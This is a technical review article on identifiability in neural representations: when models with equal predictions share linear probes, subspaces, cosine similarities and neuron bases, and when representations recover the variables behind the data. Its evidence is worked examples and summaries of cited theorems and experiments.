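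According to their Theorem 14, if one model is relationally linear for q, with Γ inside 𝒩 and Γ_q inside ℳ, then so is every model with the same next-token distribution. Linear probing and linear subspaces also carry over. These properties are shared because A relates the two models linearly inside ℳ, and composing linear maps gives a linear map. Likewise, a probe whose weights w lie in ℳ has an exact counterpart in the other model with weights Aᵀw, since w·f(x) = (Aᵀw)·f′(x).

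The weekend texts show why the conditions are necessary. Suppose we add the question "Was it a good weekend?" to each text. Both models could answer correctly, because attention lets them use every earlier token while they process the question. In the first model, the answer could be an affine function of the third entry of f(s). In the second model, the two texts have the same representation before the question, so no function of that representation can give the answer. The property holds in one model and fails in the other, even though they agree on every prediction. The theorem does not apply because Γ_q includes the third coordinate, which is outside ℳ.

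These definitions of probing and subspaces concern the model's own answers. If a probe is trained on human labels, such as whether a statement is true, its weights may not lie in ℳ. The probe may rely partly on directions that barely affect the outputs, and that part may have no counterpart in an equivalent model. We also can't predict from the theorem alone whether all equivalent models or none will have the property for a given question, so someone has to test for it in at least one model first.

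### Parallel vectors

A well-known linear pattern in language models is that the difference between the vectors for "easy" and "easiest" is roughly parallel to the difference between those for "lucky" and "luckiest". Theorem 15 guarantees only that the projections of such difference vectors onto 𝒩 stay parallel in an equivalent model.

For example, suppose every representation in two models has 0 as its third entry. In one model, the two unembedding differences are (1, 2, 0) and (2, 4, 0), which are parallel. In the other, they are (1, 2, 5) and (2, 4, −3), which have a cosine similarity of −0.17. The models make the same predictions because the third entries of these differences are always multiplied by zero. If we drop those entries, the vectors in the second model are parallel too.

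In this example, the second difference is twice the first inside 𝒩, so for every text, the log ratio of "luckiest" to "lucky" is twice that of "easiest" to "easy". Marconato and colleagues prove that two such log ratios stay in a fixed proportion across all texts exactly when the differences are parallel in 𝒩. The proof doesn't require the words to be related in meaning. Four strings of random characters could form the same pattern if their probabilities happened to vary together, so we need some knowledge of the words to interpret the pattern as "superlative".

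Researchers usually find these patterns without projecting onto 𝒩. They often plot the vectors with principal component analysis (PCA), which picks out the directions of greatest variance. If the unused parts of the vectors varied a lot, they would dominate the plot and hide the pattern, so Marconato and colleagues infer that these parts must be small in the models where PCA reveals parallel vectors. PCA normally subtracts the average first, so a large component that is the same for every text would not show up. Such a component could reconcile their inference with the finding that low-effect directions carry much of the residual stream's length.

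Equal predictions alone do not explain why the unused parts would be small. Marconato and colleagues suggest two possible explanations without deciding between them: these models may happen to satisfy the diversity condition, or the architecture or training algorithm may favour some equivalent models over others.

### What survives a change of basis

If two models with the same predictions meet the diversity condition and have the same dimension, ℳ is the whole space, and their representations differ only by an invertible matrix. We can then sort common interpretability claims by whether they must hold in both models.

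| Claim about one model | Must it hold in the other? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A flat boundary separates true statements from false ones | Yes | The boundary moves with the points |
| French texts lie in a certain 10-dimensional subspace | Yes | The matrix turns it into another 10-dimensional subspace |
| Two differences between representations are parallel | Yes | Multiples of a vector stay multiples of it |
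| Two texts have a cosine similarity of 0.9 | No | Uneven stretching changes angles |
| One text's vector is longer than another's | No | Some directions stretch more than others |
| The directions for two concepts are orthogonal | No | A shear changes right angles |
| The 512th entry tracks sentiment | No | The matrix mixes the entries |
| Most entries are zero for any given text | No | Mixing fills in the zeros |

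*Directional Linear Separability of Neural Representations* (2026) proves a more general form of the first row, which also allows an offset and a map into a larger space, as long as the map loses no dimensions. *Quantifying the Variability Collapse of Neural Networks* (2023) shows that the best linear probe also has the same loss in both models, provided that training doesn't penalise large weights, because the transformed probe may need larger ones. The third row compares only vectors of the same kind, because a representation and a probe's weights transform by different matrices and can therefore be parallel in one model but not in the other.

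Two equivalent models can even disagree about which text is the closest match by cosine similarity. In the two-number toy model from the first section, the France sentence is represented by (1, 2). Suppose text B is at (−1, 3) and text C is at (1, 0). The France sentence is closer to B, with a cosine similarity of 0.71, than to C, with 0.45. An equivalent model that multiplies these representations by A = [[2, 1], [0, 1]] makes the same predictions, but it puts the France sentence at (4, 2), B at (1, 3) and C at (2, 0). The similarities are then 0.71 with B and 0.89 with C, so C is closer.

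Cain (2026), in *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*, tested this on trained networks by inserting an invertible matrix after a hidden layer and its inverse into the final classifier. In a small network that recognises handwritten digits, the cosine similarity between two images changed by 0.13 on average. Each image's ten nearest neighbours before and after the change had a Jaccard index of 0.72, which is the number of shared neighbours divided by the number of distinct neighbours across both lists. This means that closer to 16% of neighbours changed. Cain reads the index as a 28% change, but two lists of ten that share eight items, a 20% change, already have a Jaccard index of only 0.67.

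In a small image network trained on CIFAR-10, Cain varied how unevenly the matrix stretched the space. A pure rotation left the similarities intact. When the largest stretch was 20 times the smallest, about 37% of images had a new nearest neighbour, although the predictions stayed the same. Because Cain chose these matrices, the experiment does not measure how much the similarities differ between separately trained networks. Kornblith and colleagues found similar main directions in such networks, which suggests that the real differences may be milder.

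To compare angles, a researcher can first *whiten* both sets of representations, rescaling them until they vary equally in every direction. Two linearly equivalent models then differ only by a rotation, so their cosine similarities agree. However, whitening also makes directions that contain mostly noise count as much as the main ones.

Another option is to measure distance through the predictions. Park, Nief and colleagues (2026), in *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, argue that two representations should count as close if they produce similar output distributions, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. This distance is the same in every model with the same predictions. It also ignores anything outside ℳ, so the two weekend texts would be at distance zero even in the model that stores their sentiment.

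### From the same training data to the same predictions

Like Roeder and colleagues' theorem, Marconato and colleagues' result covers only models with the same vocabulary. They expect a version of it to hold for the tokens that two different vocabularies share, but have not proved it.

Marconato and colleagues point out that, for models that do share a vocabulary, good training on the same data guarantees the same distribution, and so extended linear equivalence, only if both models have enough capacity to match the data distribution exactly. The length of the representation limits which distributions a model can express, and there may be no finite length that is enough for human text. Two models that can't match the data distribution exactly can learn different approximations of it.

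The softmax creates a further obstacle because it gives every token a probability above zero. Some sequences of tokens never occur in human text, and a model could match their true probability of zero only with an infinitely negative logit. Training can keep lowering these logits but never reach that value, so two runs that stop at different points may give such a sequence different probabilities.

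## Hidden layers, where the theory is weaker

The theorems so far concern the last representation before the output, f(x), which the model turns into logits with only a dot product. Most interpretability researchers place their probes, steering directions and sparse autoencoders in the middle of the network, where two models can make equal predictions without their representations being linearly related. Many nonlinear layers follow a middle layer, and a later one can undo a nonlinear change that an earlier one made.

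### How a later layer can undo an earlier one

Suppose a model represents each text at a middle layer by a single number h, which the remaining layers pass on unchanged. A second model starts from the same h, but one of its layers adds 2 × max(0, h). The result, h′, is three times h when h is positive and equal to h otherwise. A later layer subtracts ⅔ × max(0, h′), which restores h exactly. Each step takes one hidden neuron that computes max(0, ·), a function known as *ReLU*.

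| Text | First model, h | Second model, h′ | Second model after its later layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −2 | −2 | −2 |
| B | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| E | 2 | 6 | 2 |

The two models make the same predictions, but no linear map takes h to h′, even with an offset. Such a map preserves midpoints. In the first model, text C is midway between B and D. In the second, B and D are at −1 and 3, so the map would have to put C at 1, but C is at 0. The best straight line fitted to the five points still has an R² of 0.93, so a high score at a middle layer does not prove that the relation is linear.

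A probe can fail outright when each text is represented by two numbers. Suppose the first model puts three true statements at (−2, 1), (0, 1) and (2, 1), and three false ones at (−2, 0), (0, 0) and (2, 0). A probe that reads the second number separates the two groups. In the second model, one layer adds the absolute value of the first number to the second number, and a later layer subtracts it again. Between those layers, the true statements are at (−2, 3), (0, 1) and (2, 3), and the false ones are at (−2, 2), (0, 0) and (2, 2). The true statement at (0, 1) lies inside the triangle formed by the false ones, so no straight line separates the two groups. Marconato and colleagues' all-or-none result therefore does not extend to middle layers without further assumptions.

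### Whether linear read-outs force linear structure

Much of the communication inside a transformer is linear, which might seem to prevent it from doing this. An attention head, for example, copies information from one token to another by multiplying the first token's vector by fixed matrices. *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (Saurez, Lee and Har, 2026) argues that such read-outs make linear structure necessary. Its theorem covers any feature, such as being about France, that a model can recover as a weighted sum of a representation's entries. If two texts give the same sum, their representations differ only in directions at right angles to the vector of weights. So the information the read-out uses must lie in a subspace that depends on the feature and the model's parameters but not on the text.

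This is valid, but it assumes that a linear read-out exists, which is the point in question. In the second model above, no linear read-out recovers truth at the middle layer, even though a later layer represents it linearly. The subspace also comes from one model's weights, and the theorem doesn't relate it to the subspace in another model. Saurez and colleagues' experiments don't relate different models' subspaces either. In 91.5% of the attention heads of Llama-3-8B, the vector for a country's name aligned better with descriptions of that country, such as "the country of the Eiffel Tower", than with descriptions of other countries. Finding this in a second model would show that both encode countries linearly, but each could use its own directions.

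One experiment by Saurez and colleagues bears on agreement between models because the same architecture learned the same task with two different hidden geometries. They trained a two-layer transformer on division modulo 97 and replaced its linear output head with a small nonlinear network, so that the transformer's final vector acted as a middle layer. The model reached about 95% accuracy on held-out problems, but a linear probe on the same vectors reached only about 20%. With other random seeds, the model arranged the numbers in a circle, as earlier researchers had seen in transformers that learned modular arithmetic, and the probe succeeded. Saurez and colleagues conclude that linear heads constrain the geometry in a way that nonlinear heads don't.

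### A bound for later layers that barely distort distances

To force agreement at a middle layer, we have to limit what the later layers can do. Nelson, Fumero and colleagues do this in *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning*. Write h(x) for the middle-layer representation, which has D entries, and u for the function that the later layers compute from it. The later layers are *locally bi-Lipschitz* with constant 1 + L if any two nearby vectors v and w satisfy

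‖v − w‖ / (1 + L) ≤ ‖u(v) − u(w)‖ ≤ (1 + L) ‖v − w‖.

With L = 0.1, the later layers stretch or shrink small distances by at most a factor of 1.1. With L = 0, they preserve distances exactly.

Theorem 1 applies when training to the optimum always produces the same outputs u(h(x)). Some combination of a rotation, a reflection and a shift then brings one model's middle-layer representations to within

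ε = c_D √(2L + L²) Δ

of the other's, for essentially every input. Here Δ is the largest distance between two representations in a model, and c_D is a constant that depends only on D.

The proof starts from the equal outputs, u(h(x)) = u′(h′(x)). Applying u and then the inverse of u′ turns h(x) into h′(x). Each step changes distances by a factor of at most 1 + L, so together the two change distances by a factor of at most (1 + L)² = 1 + 2L + L². No distance then changes by more than (2L + L²)Δ. Alestalo, Trotsenko and Väisälä proved in 2001 that a map that changes distances this little is within c_D √(2L + L²) Δ of a rigid motion.

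In the one-dimensional example, the second model's later layer shrinks some distances by a factor of 3, so L is 2 and the theorem permits a large departure from rigidity. The bound is loose even when L is small, because the square root grows quickly near zero and c_D is large (Nelson and colleagues give c₃ as about 18.8).

| L | √(2L + L²) | Bound for D = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.14 | 2.7 Δ |
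| 0.1 | 0.46 | 8.6 Δ |
| 1 | 1.73 | 33 Δ |

All three bounds are too wide to be informative. If we shift one model's representations until a single text coincides in both, without rotating them, no other text can be off by more than about 2Δ. To get the bound below Δ in three dimensions, L must be under about 0.0014. Adding dimensions does not help, since c_D never falls as D rises, and language models have thousands of dimensions. The theorem is most useful for describing the limit in which two models' middle layers approach exact agreement, up to a rigid motion, as the later layers approach perfect preservation of distances.

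Nelson and colleagues acknowledge that L is difficult to measure. They argue indirectly that it may be small, because weight decay, residual connections and other common techniques push networks towards *dynamical isometry*, where a network stretches small changes to its input by factors that are all close to 1. But even if every factor were between 0.9 and 1.1, L would be about 0.11 and the three-dimensional bound would be about 9Δ.

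Language models also fit the other assumptions poorly. The proof requires the two models to have equal outputs, but the last layer of a GPT-style model is identifiable only up to an invertible matrix. If that matrix stretches space unevenly, the two models' middle layers need not be close to a rotation of each other. Using log-probabilities as the outputs would make the outputs equal whenever the predictions are, but u would then include the unembedding matrix. In GPT-2, that matrix shrinks some directions almost to nothing, so L would be enormous.

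The theorem also requires that the later layers lose no information, but a model may store something at a middle layer and discard it later. The theorem further requires the representations to fill a convex region, so that bounds on small distances can be added up along the straight line between any two points. Texts are discrete, so their representations are separate points and don't fill such a region.

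### Tests on trained networks

Nelson and colleagues first tested the theorem on *autoencoders*, networks that compress an input and then reconstruct it. They trained pairs of autoencoders to compress each image of a handwritten digit to two numbers, and varied how much the decoder could distort distances. As the decoder came closer to preserving distances, the error after the best rigid alignment fell towards zero, although the reconstructions were imperfect. At the extreme setting, the decoder is linear and preserves distances by design, so agreement up to a rotation is unsurprising. The results at intermediate settings are more informative, and they follow the predicted trend. However, they fitted the predicted curve with a free scale and offset, so the test does not check the size of c_D.

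They then compared pairs of published models. The table gives the average error as a share of the largest distance between two representations. "One to one" means that each coordinate in one model corresponds to a single coordinate in the other, possibly with its sign flipped. The rigid maps could also rescale the whole space.

| Pair of models | One to one | Rigid | Linear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M, a small language model | 0.219 | 0.150 | 0.131 |
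| Masked autoencoders, first pair | 0.197 | 0.109 | 0.036 |
| Masked autoencoders, second pair | 0.218 | 0.104 | 0.048 |
| ResNet-18, an image classifier | 0.382 | 0.206 | 0.175 |

The Pythia and ResNet representations come from the last layer before the output, which Roeder and colleagues' theorem already covers, so none of these tests examined a middle layer of a language model. Nelson and colleagues describe Pythia's linear alignment as excellent, but its error is around three times that of the masked autoencoders, which learn to fill in hidden parts of an image.

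The masked autoencoders are the better test of Theorem 1, because a nonlinear decoder follows the representation. The theorem predicts a nearly rigid relation, but an unrestricted linear map cut the error by more than half compared with the best rigid one. For Pythia, where the theory predicts only a linear relation, the unrestricted map improved on the rigid one by just 13%. Nelson and colleagues scored every map on the data they had used to fit it, which favours the linear map because it has the most adjustable weights. They also applied independent component analysis to each model's representations, a step that matters more for recovering the variables behind the data. It closed 25% to 59% of the gap between one-to-one matching and the best rigid map.

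### Rotating the residual stream

Some differences between two models' middle layers cannot affect the outputs, because they come from exact symmetries of the architecture. In a transformer, the main symmetry is the rotation of the residual stream that Elhage, Lasenby and Olah tested. *ARO* (2026), a paper on training algorithms, explains that the rotation must be the same at all layers because every layer adds to the same running total.

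Normalisation limits this freedom. Many current models use *RMSNorm*, which divides a vector by the root mean square of its entries and then multiplies each entry by its own learned *gain*. Rotation does not change the root mean square, but it interferes with the gains. If we swap two coordinates, we can swap their gains too, but if we rotate them by 45 degrees, the gains become a stretch along a diagonal, which cannot be written as one gain per coordinate.

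Sweeney (2026), in *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers*, proved that with the gains in place and all different, RMSNorm allows only rotations and reflections that reorder coordinates and flip signs. The older LayerNorm also subtracts the average of the entries, which flipping one sign would change, so it allows only reordering and flipping all the signs at once. Random permitted changes to seven models moved no logit by more than 0.00013, while flipping signs independently in GPT-2, which uses LayerNorm, moved logits by as much as 105.8.

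A researcher can restore all the rotations by multiplying the gains into the next weight matrix, which does not change what the model computes. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) shows that this also works for LayerNorm if the neighbouring weights absorb the subtraction of the average. But the stream still has less freedom than the last layer, where any invertible matrix cancels. An uneven stretch would change the root mean square by different amounts for different texts, so no fixed change to the weights could compensate.

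Attention heads also have symmetries. A head decides which tokens to attend to by taking the dot product of a *query* vector and a *key* vector. Multiplying the queries by an invertible matrix and the keys by its inverse transpose leaves this product unchanged, as with f and g. *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (2026) notes that position encodings can restrict this symmetry. One common type rotates queries and keys by an angle that depends on the token's position. According to *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026), scaling a head's queries up and its keys down by the same factor still leaves the product unchanged under this encoding.

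These symmetries always preserve the outputs, but models with equal outputs can also differ in other ways. The ReLU examples above, for instance, involve nonlinear changes that no rotation can reproduce.

### Why neurons resist rotation

Each transformer layer also contains an *MLP block*. It multiplies the stream's vector by a matrix to get several thousand numbers, applies a nonlinear function, and multiplies the result by a second matrix to return to the stream. The numbers in between are the model's neurons. In the simplest design, the block applies the function to each number separately, so it treats the coordinate axes differently from other directions.

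For instance, two neurons with ReLU map the inputs (1, −1) and (1, −2) to the same output, (1, 0). If we first rotate the inputs by 90 degrees, they become (1, 1) and (2, 1), which ReLU leaves unchanged. To undo the rotation, the next matrix would have to send these two different vectors to (1, 0), and an invertible matrix cannot do that.

*On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (Godfrey, Brown and colleagues, 2022) works out which invertible matrices can pass through a nonlinear function in this way. For ReLU, only matrices that reorder neurons and multiply each by a positive number can. For sigmoid, only reordering works. *Relative Representations* (2024) adds that GELU allows nothing beyond reordering and rescaling. Many recent models use SwiGLU blocks, in which each neuron is the product of two numbers, one of them passed through a nonlinear function.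 Rescaling the other number leaves the block's output unchanged if the next matrix is adjusted to compensate.

Godfrey and colleagues checked this on a small image network. They transformed the inputs to one layer's ReLU functions, froze the network up to that point, and retrained the rest. Accuracy fell much less after a random reordering and rescaling than after a random rotation. They also counted how many units in larger image networks responded to a recognisable visual concept. Rotating the units lowered the count in networks where a ReLU had produced them, but not in two networks without an activation function at that point. This gives researchers a reason to study individual neurons in MLP blocks, but the same reason does not apply to individual coordinates of the residual stream.

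### Matching neurons one to one

A one-to-one match between neurons is a special kind of linear map, whose matrix has a single non-zero entry in each row and column. For 1,000 neurons in each model, it has 1,000 adjustable scales and a choice of pairing, whereas a general matrix has a million weights. Two models can therefore be linearly related without their neurons matching one-to-one.

Separately trained networks usually have only the weaker relation. Godfrey and colleagues used a small trained map to join the early layers of one image network to the later layers of another. When the map could only reorder neurons and rescale them by positive factors, the combined network lost less than about 10% accuracy at most layers. An unrestricted linear map still did significantly better, so the two networks did not contain the same neurons in a different order.

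Sweeney found a sharper contrast in the residual streams of language models. Among models fine-tuned from the same base, 96% to 100% of coordinates kept the same position. One-to-one maps of the whole stream between separate pretraining runs, such as Qwen2 and Qwen2.5, did worse on held-out text than predicting the average, and only 0.5% to 3.1% of coordinates had a stable partner. We would expect this if training sets the stream's rotation largely at random.

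Several researchers argued in 2026 that neurons are much easier to interpret than the field had assumed. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that MLP neurons describe a model's computations as sparsely as sparse autoencoders do. In October, Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* estimated that about 90% of "neuron poles" (a neuron's positive or negative activations, counted separately) in Qwen3-32B have one main job. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, cautions that the figure depends on how one separates jobs and how many weak activations one counts.

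*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, Anthropic, November 2026) examines what neurons add to the residual stream. A neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases sampled, and its output kept roughly the same meaning across most layers.

How many neurons a model needs is less settled. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026), by Cammarata's colleagues Tigges, Kowal and others, reports that switching off the weakest 92.2% of expert-neuron activations in one Qwen model raised its loss by only 2.9%. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) allowed the same 2.9% rise in loss in 23 open models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed per token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose about twentyfold.

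These studies concern neurons within one model at a time, and two models could both have neurons with clear meanings without having the same ones. In Cammarata's own work on image networks, one neuron in a small network responded to many kinds of car, while larger networks had separate neurons for specific kinds. These neurons can't be matched one to one, but a linear map could approximate the general car neuron by adding up the specific ones.

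## From agreement between models to the variables behind the data

A linear map describes how one model's representations relate to another's, but many interpretability claims concern something outside both models, such as where an object is in a photograph. *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* defines both kinds of claim. Let u(x) stand for the variables that generated an input x. Structural identifiability means that after every successful training run, some allowed transformation brings the model's representation f(x) to within a small error of u(x) for essentially every input. Statistical identifiability requires only that such a transformation bring f(x) that close to the representation from another run. Two runs that both recover u must therefore match each other, but two runs can match without recovering u.

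### Two models that agree and miss the variable

Suppose every image shows a single dot, with horizontal position u₁ and brightness u₂. One model stores (u₁ + u₂, u₁ − u₂) and another stores (2u₁, u₁ + u₂). If we call the first model's entries p and q, the second model's entries are p + q and p, so a fixed matrix converts one representation into the other without error.

Neither entry in the first model represents position alone, because both also change with brightness. A probe with weights (0.5, 0.5) still recovers position exactly, but a researcher who looked at one entry at a time would miss this.

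Now suppose that both models store the cube of u₁ in its place.

| Position, brightness | First model | Second model | First model, cubed | Second model, cubed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (1, 1) | (2, 1) | (1, 1) | (2, 1) |
| (2, 0) | (2, 2) | (4, 2) | (8, 8) | (16, 8) |
| (2, 1) | (3, 1) | (4, 3) | (9, 7) | (16, 9) |

The same matrix still converts the first model's representation into the second's perfectly, but neither representation is still linear in the dot's position. A linear probe might not reveal this. If the positions are −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2 and brightness varies independently, the best linear probe for position has an R² of 0.89. We could also replace u₁ and u₂ with any invertible transformation of the pair, and the models would agree just as well. Comparing models with each other therefore can't show that either has recovered position.

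A map can convert one model's representations perfectly into another's without matching the two models' concepts one to one. Dhimoila, Picard and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity*, call the conversion *translation* and the matching *concept consistency*. In their experiments with sparse autoencoders, training for one did not reliably produce the other.

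### Assumptions that close the gap

Several theorems connect a representation to the variables behind the data. Each assumes something about how those variables behave and applies to a model that has reached the lowest possible loss on unlimited data.

| Training task | Assumption about the data | What the representation recovers |
|---|---|---|
| Nonlinear ICA: recognise which value of a side variable, such as the time, belongs with an input | The variables are independent once the side variable is known, and it changes them in enough different ways | Each variable, possibly through an invertible curve |
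| Contrastive learning: recognise which inputs belong together | The variables are spread evenly over a sphere, and related inputs cluster in a specific way | The variables, up to rotation, reflection and scale |
| Classification | Each class clusters around its own point on a sphere | The variables, up to a linear map |
| Next-token prediction | Discrete concepts carry all the information that links a text to its next token | The log-probabilities of the concepts, after a linear map |

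The first row gives the result of Hyvärinen and colleagues, which guarantees that a model recovers each variable separately, but possibly transformed by a nonlinear function. A model that stored u₁³ and u₂ would therefore satisfy the guarantee.

The contrastive result rules out such curves. In *Contrastive Learning Inverts the Data Generating Process*, Zimmermann, Sharma and colleagues (2021) consider training on pairs of related inputs, such as two crops of one photograph. They assume that the variables z behind the first input are spread evenly over a sphere. Given z, the variables z̃ behind the second input are assumed to follow a *von Mises–Fisher distribution*, the equivalent of a bell curve on a sphere, centred on z with density proportional to exp(κ z·z̃). The larger κ is, the closer z̃ tends to be to z. They also assume that different settings of the variables never produce the same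 input.

With unlimited unrelated examples for comparison, the loss measures the mismatch between this distribution and the one the model's dot products imply. The loss is lowest when the two distributions are equal, which makes the dot products between representations proportional to those between the true variables. A map that preserves dot products on a sphere up to scale can only rotate, reflect and rescale the sphere.

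Zimmermann and colleagues tested this by passing ten variables through a random invertible network and training a second network on the results. They tried twelve settings, eleven of which broke an assumption. In all twelve, a linear map from the learned representation to the true variables had an R² of at least 98%, compared with 62% to 68% for a linear map from the raw inputs. But the method failed when they bunched the variables so tightly that related inputs were no closer together than unrelated ones.

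*Cross-Entropy Is All You Need To Invert the Data Generating Process* (Reizinger, Bizeul and colleagues, 2024) extends the argument to ordinary classifiers. In its model of the data, each class has a centre on the sphere, and the variables behind each image follow a von Mises–Fisher distribution around the centre of its class. If there are enough classes and their centres are spread out, a classifier with the lowest possible loss has a representation that is linear in the variables. The labels do not have to be meaningful, so the theorem also covers a method that treats every training image as its own class.

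In their simulations, R² was 99.8% with 5 variables, 97.2% with 10 and 82.1% with 20. It fell to 65.5% when they concentrated each class tightly around its centre. On synthetic and photographed scenes with known factors, such as an object's position or size, linear predictions from a trained image network correlated with the factors at 0.71 to 0.99, while predictions from raw pixels correlated at 0.04 to 0.92.

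The tests on scenes are weaker than the theorem, because the network's representations had 512 dimensions and the scenes had only a few factors. A linear decoder can recover u₁ perfectly from a representation that contains both u₁ and u₁³, but that representation is not a linear function of u₁. The tests on real photographs used human annotations in place of the factors. Linear decoders usually beat chance, but some annotations, such as "darker", could also be decoded from an untrained network.

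### Recovering concepts from the next token

For language models, Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *I Predict Therefore I Am*, assume that a set of discrete concepts c generates both a text x and its next token y, and that x and y are independent once c is known. If the concepts are language (English or French) and sentiment (positive or negative), c has four possible values. Their result is

f(x) ≈ A [log p(c | x)] + b,

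where the bracket is a list with one log-probability for each value of c. The representation is therefore linear in how probable each combination of concepts is, given the text.

The proof starts from Bayes' rule, which gives, for every value of c,

log p(y | x) = log p(c | x) + log p(y | c) − log p(c | x, y).

Liu and colleagues average this over the concepts that tend to accompany the token y and subtract the same expression for a reference token. This leaves a linear function of the log-probabilities, a constant and a remainder. They then solve for f(x) using enough tokens to satisfy the diversity condition, as Roeder and colleagues do.

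To make the remainder small, Liu and colleagues assume that the text and next token together almost determine the concepts, and that the tokens in the proof imply nearly the same distribution over concepts. The second assumption is hard to accept for tokens such as "goal" and "parliament", which suggest different topics. It also shrinks the weights on the concepts, because the paper builds A from the differences between these distributions.

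The map A generally can't be inverted either. Thirty yes-or-no concepts have more than a billion combinations, while a representation has a few thousand numbers, so A loses most of the detail in the log-probabilities.

Liu and colleagues tested the theory on 27 contrasts between words that differ in one concept. For each contrast, they computed the difference between the words' representations and trained a linear classifier to separate the two sides. In Llama and Pythia models, each classifier's weights aligned with the difference for its own contrast and much less with the other 26. This agrees with the theory but is weak evidence for it, because the weights of a classifier trained to separate two groups will usually point from one group to the other, however the data were generated.

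### Which assumptions researchers can check

Researchers can check the assumptions about the model itself by computing whether the unembedding differences span the space, counting the classes, and measuring how well the model predicts held-out data. But held-out loss doesn't show how close the model is to the optimum, because nobody knows the lowest possible loss for human text.

The assumptions about the hidden variables are much harder to check. Nelson and colleagues say the contrastive assumption is impossible to validate without access to the true variables. The assumptions of independence given a side variable and of von Mises–Fisher clusters are also impossible to validate without that access. Researchers know the true variables for synthetic images because they wrote the program that draws the images.

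Some assumptions are clearly false for real data. The results for contrastive learning and classification both assume that different settings of the variables never produce the same input, but if one object hides another in a photograph, moving the hidden object may not change any pixels. Liu and colleagues drop this assumption for text because a writer's intent may not be recoverable from the words.

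The conclusion is sometimes easier to test than the assumptions. A researcher can move an object in front of a camera and check whether the representation moves along a straight line at a steady rate. This tests only the variables that the researcher thinks of and can control.

### Choosing axes with independent component analysis

The first model stores (u₁ + u₂, u₁ − u₂), so it recovers the variables up to a linear map. When a representation does this, ICA can find the variables' axes without labels, provided that the variables are independent and at most one is Gaussian.

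The first step, whitening, reduces the linear ambiguity to a rotation or reflection. ICA then searches for the rotation that makes each coordinate look least like a Gaussian. This works because a weighted sum of independent variables looks more Gaussian than the variables themselves.

For example, let u₁ and u₂ each be −1 or 1 with equal probability, so that the data sit at the corners of a square. One measure of shape is the average fourth power of a coordinate, which is 3 for a Gaussian with variance 1. Along a direction at angle θ to the u₁ axis, the average is

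1 + sin²(2θ).

The coordinate's kurtosis is 1 along the true axes and rises to 2 at 45 degrees, where the coordinate is an equal mixture of the two variables. The values furthest from 3 are at 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees, which correspond to u₁, u₂, −u₁ and −u₂. ICA therefore recovers the variables but not their order or signs.

If both variables are Gaussian, the data form a round cloud whose density depends only on the distance from the centre. Rotating the cloud leaves it unchanged, and the average fourth power is 3 in every direction, so we cannot recover the original axes from any statistic of the data, however many examples we collect.

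Zimmermann and colleagues saw a similar effect when they used contrastive learning to recover each variable separately. With non-normal distributions that met their assumptions, the recovered variables had an average correlation of about 99% or more with the true ones. When the variables had no fixed limits and either the data or the training objective used a normal distribution, the correlation fell to between 44% and 60%, compared with 47% for the raw inputs. When the variables were kept inside a box, the correlation stayed above 99% even with normal distributions, probably because the sides of the box mark the axes.

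ICA applies only a linear map, so it can't undo a nonlinear transformation. If the two models in the dot example store u₁³, ICA can give both the same axes, apart from order and sign, but one of those axes will track the cube of the position. ICA also makes the strong assumption that the variables are independent. In real photographs, an object's size in the image and its height in the frame often vary together because both depend on its distance.

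### Disentangling images and cells

Nelson and colleagues combined ICA with their hidden-layer theorem, which limits how much the later layers can distort distances. If the process that generates the data also barely distorts distances, and its variables are independent and non-Gaussian, an autoencoder with perfect reconstructions approximately recovers those variables, up to order and sign. A white square sliding across a black background meets the distance condition, because each small step changes the same number of pixels. Objects that also change size stretch distances unevenly, but the theorem still applies if their range of sizes is limited.

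They tested this on three sets of rendered images and one set of photographs of a robot arm, all with known factors. They trained ordinary autoencoders and applied ICA to the compressed representations. The table gives average scores out of 1. *Modularity* is high when each coordinate encodes only one factor, *explicitness* is high when the coordinates together capture every factor, and *compactness* is high when each factor occupies only one coordinate.

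| Method | Modularity | Explicitness | Compactness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder | 0.39 | 0.76 | 0.25 |
| Autoencoder with ICA | 0.65 | 0.83 | 0.40 |
| β-VAE, designed to separate factors | 0.59 | 0.81 | 0.55 |
| β-TCVAE, designed to separate factors | 0.58 | 0.72 | 0.59 |

ICA greatly improved modularity, and the simple method beat both specialised ones on this measure. It did worse on compactness, and on the robot photographs its modularity was lower than β-TCVAE's (0.44 against 0.51). Nelson and colleagues also used the known factors to choose each model's settings, which is impossible when the factors are unknown.

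Nelson and colleagues then studied microscope images of cells in which researchers had disabled a gene. Differences between laboratories, microscopes and plates (the trays that hold the samples) can hide the biological effect. They trained classifiers on representations from OpenPhenom, a large masked autoencoder, to tell altered cells from normal ones, and tested them on plates left out of training. *AUROC* is the chance that a classifier ranks a random altered sample above a random normal one, so guessing scores 0.5. *Concentration* measures how much better the most useful quarter of the coordinates predict the change than the rest do.

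| Coordinates | AUROC, average of six genes | Concentration |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.69 | 0.16 |
| Whitened | 0.72 | 0.33 |
| Whitened, random rotation | 0.70 | 0.29 |
| Whitened, then ICA | 0.73 | 0.39 |

Whitening provided more than half of the improvement. ICA added a small gain for every gene, between 0.004 and 0.025, while a random rotation usually made the results worse. The choice of axes can matter here because the classifiers were decision trees, which split the data on one coordinate at a time. ICA is therefore useful for this task, but the gain doesn't show that the new axes are the true biological variables, which are unknown for these images.

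### The Platonic representation hypothesis

The Platonic representation hypothesis, that networks converge on a shared statistical model of reality, is the strongest claim that agreement between models reflects the world. Huh and colleagues proposed it in 2024 after finding that image models and language models arranged pictures and their captions more similarly as the models improved.

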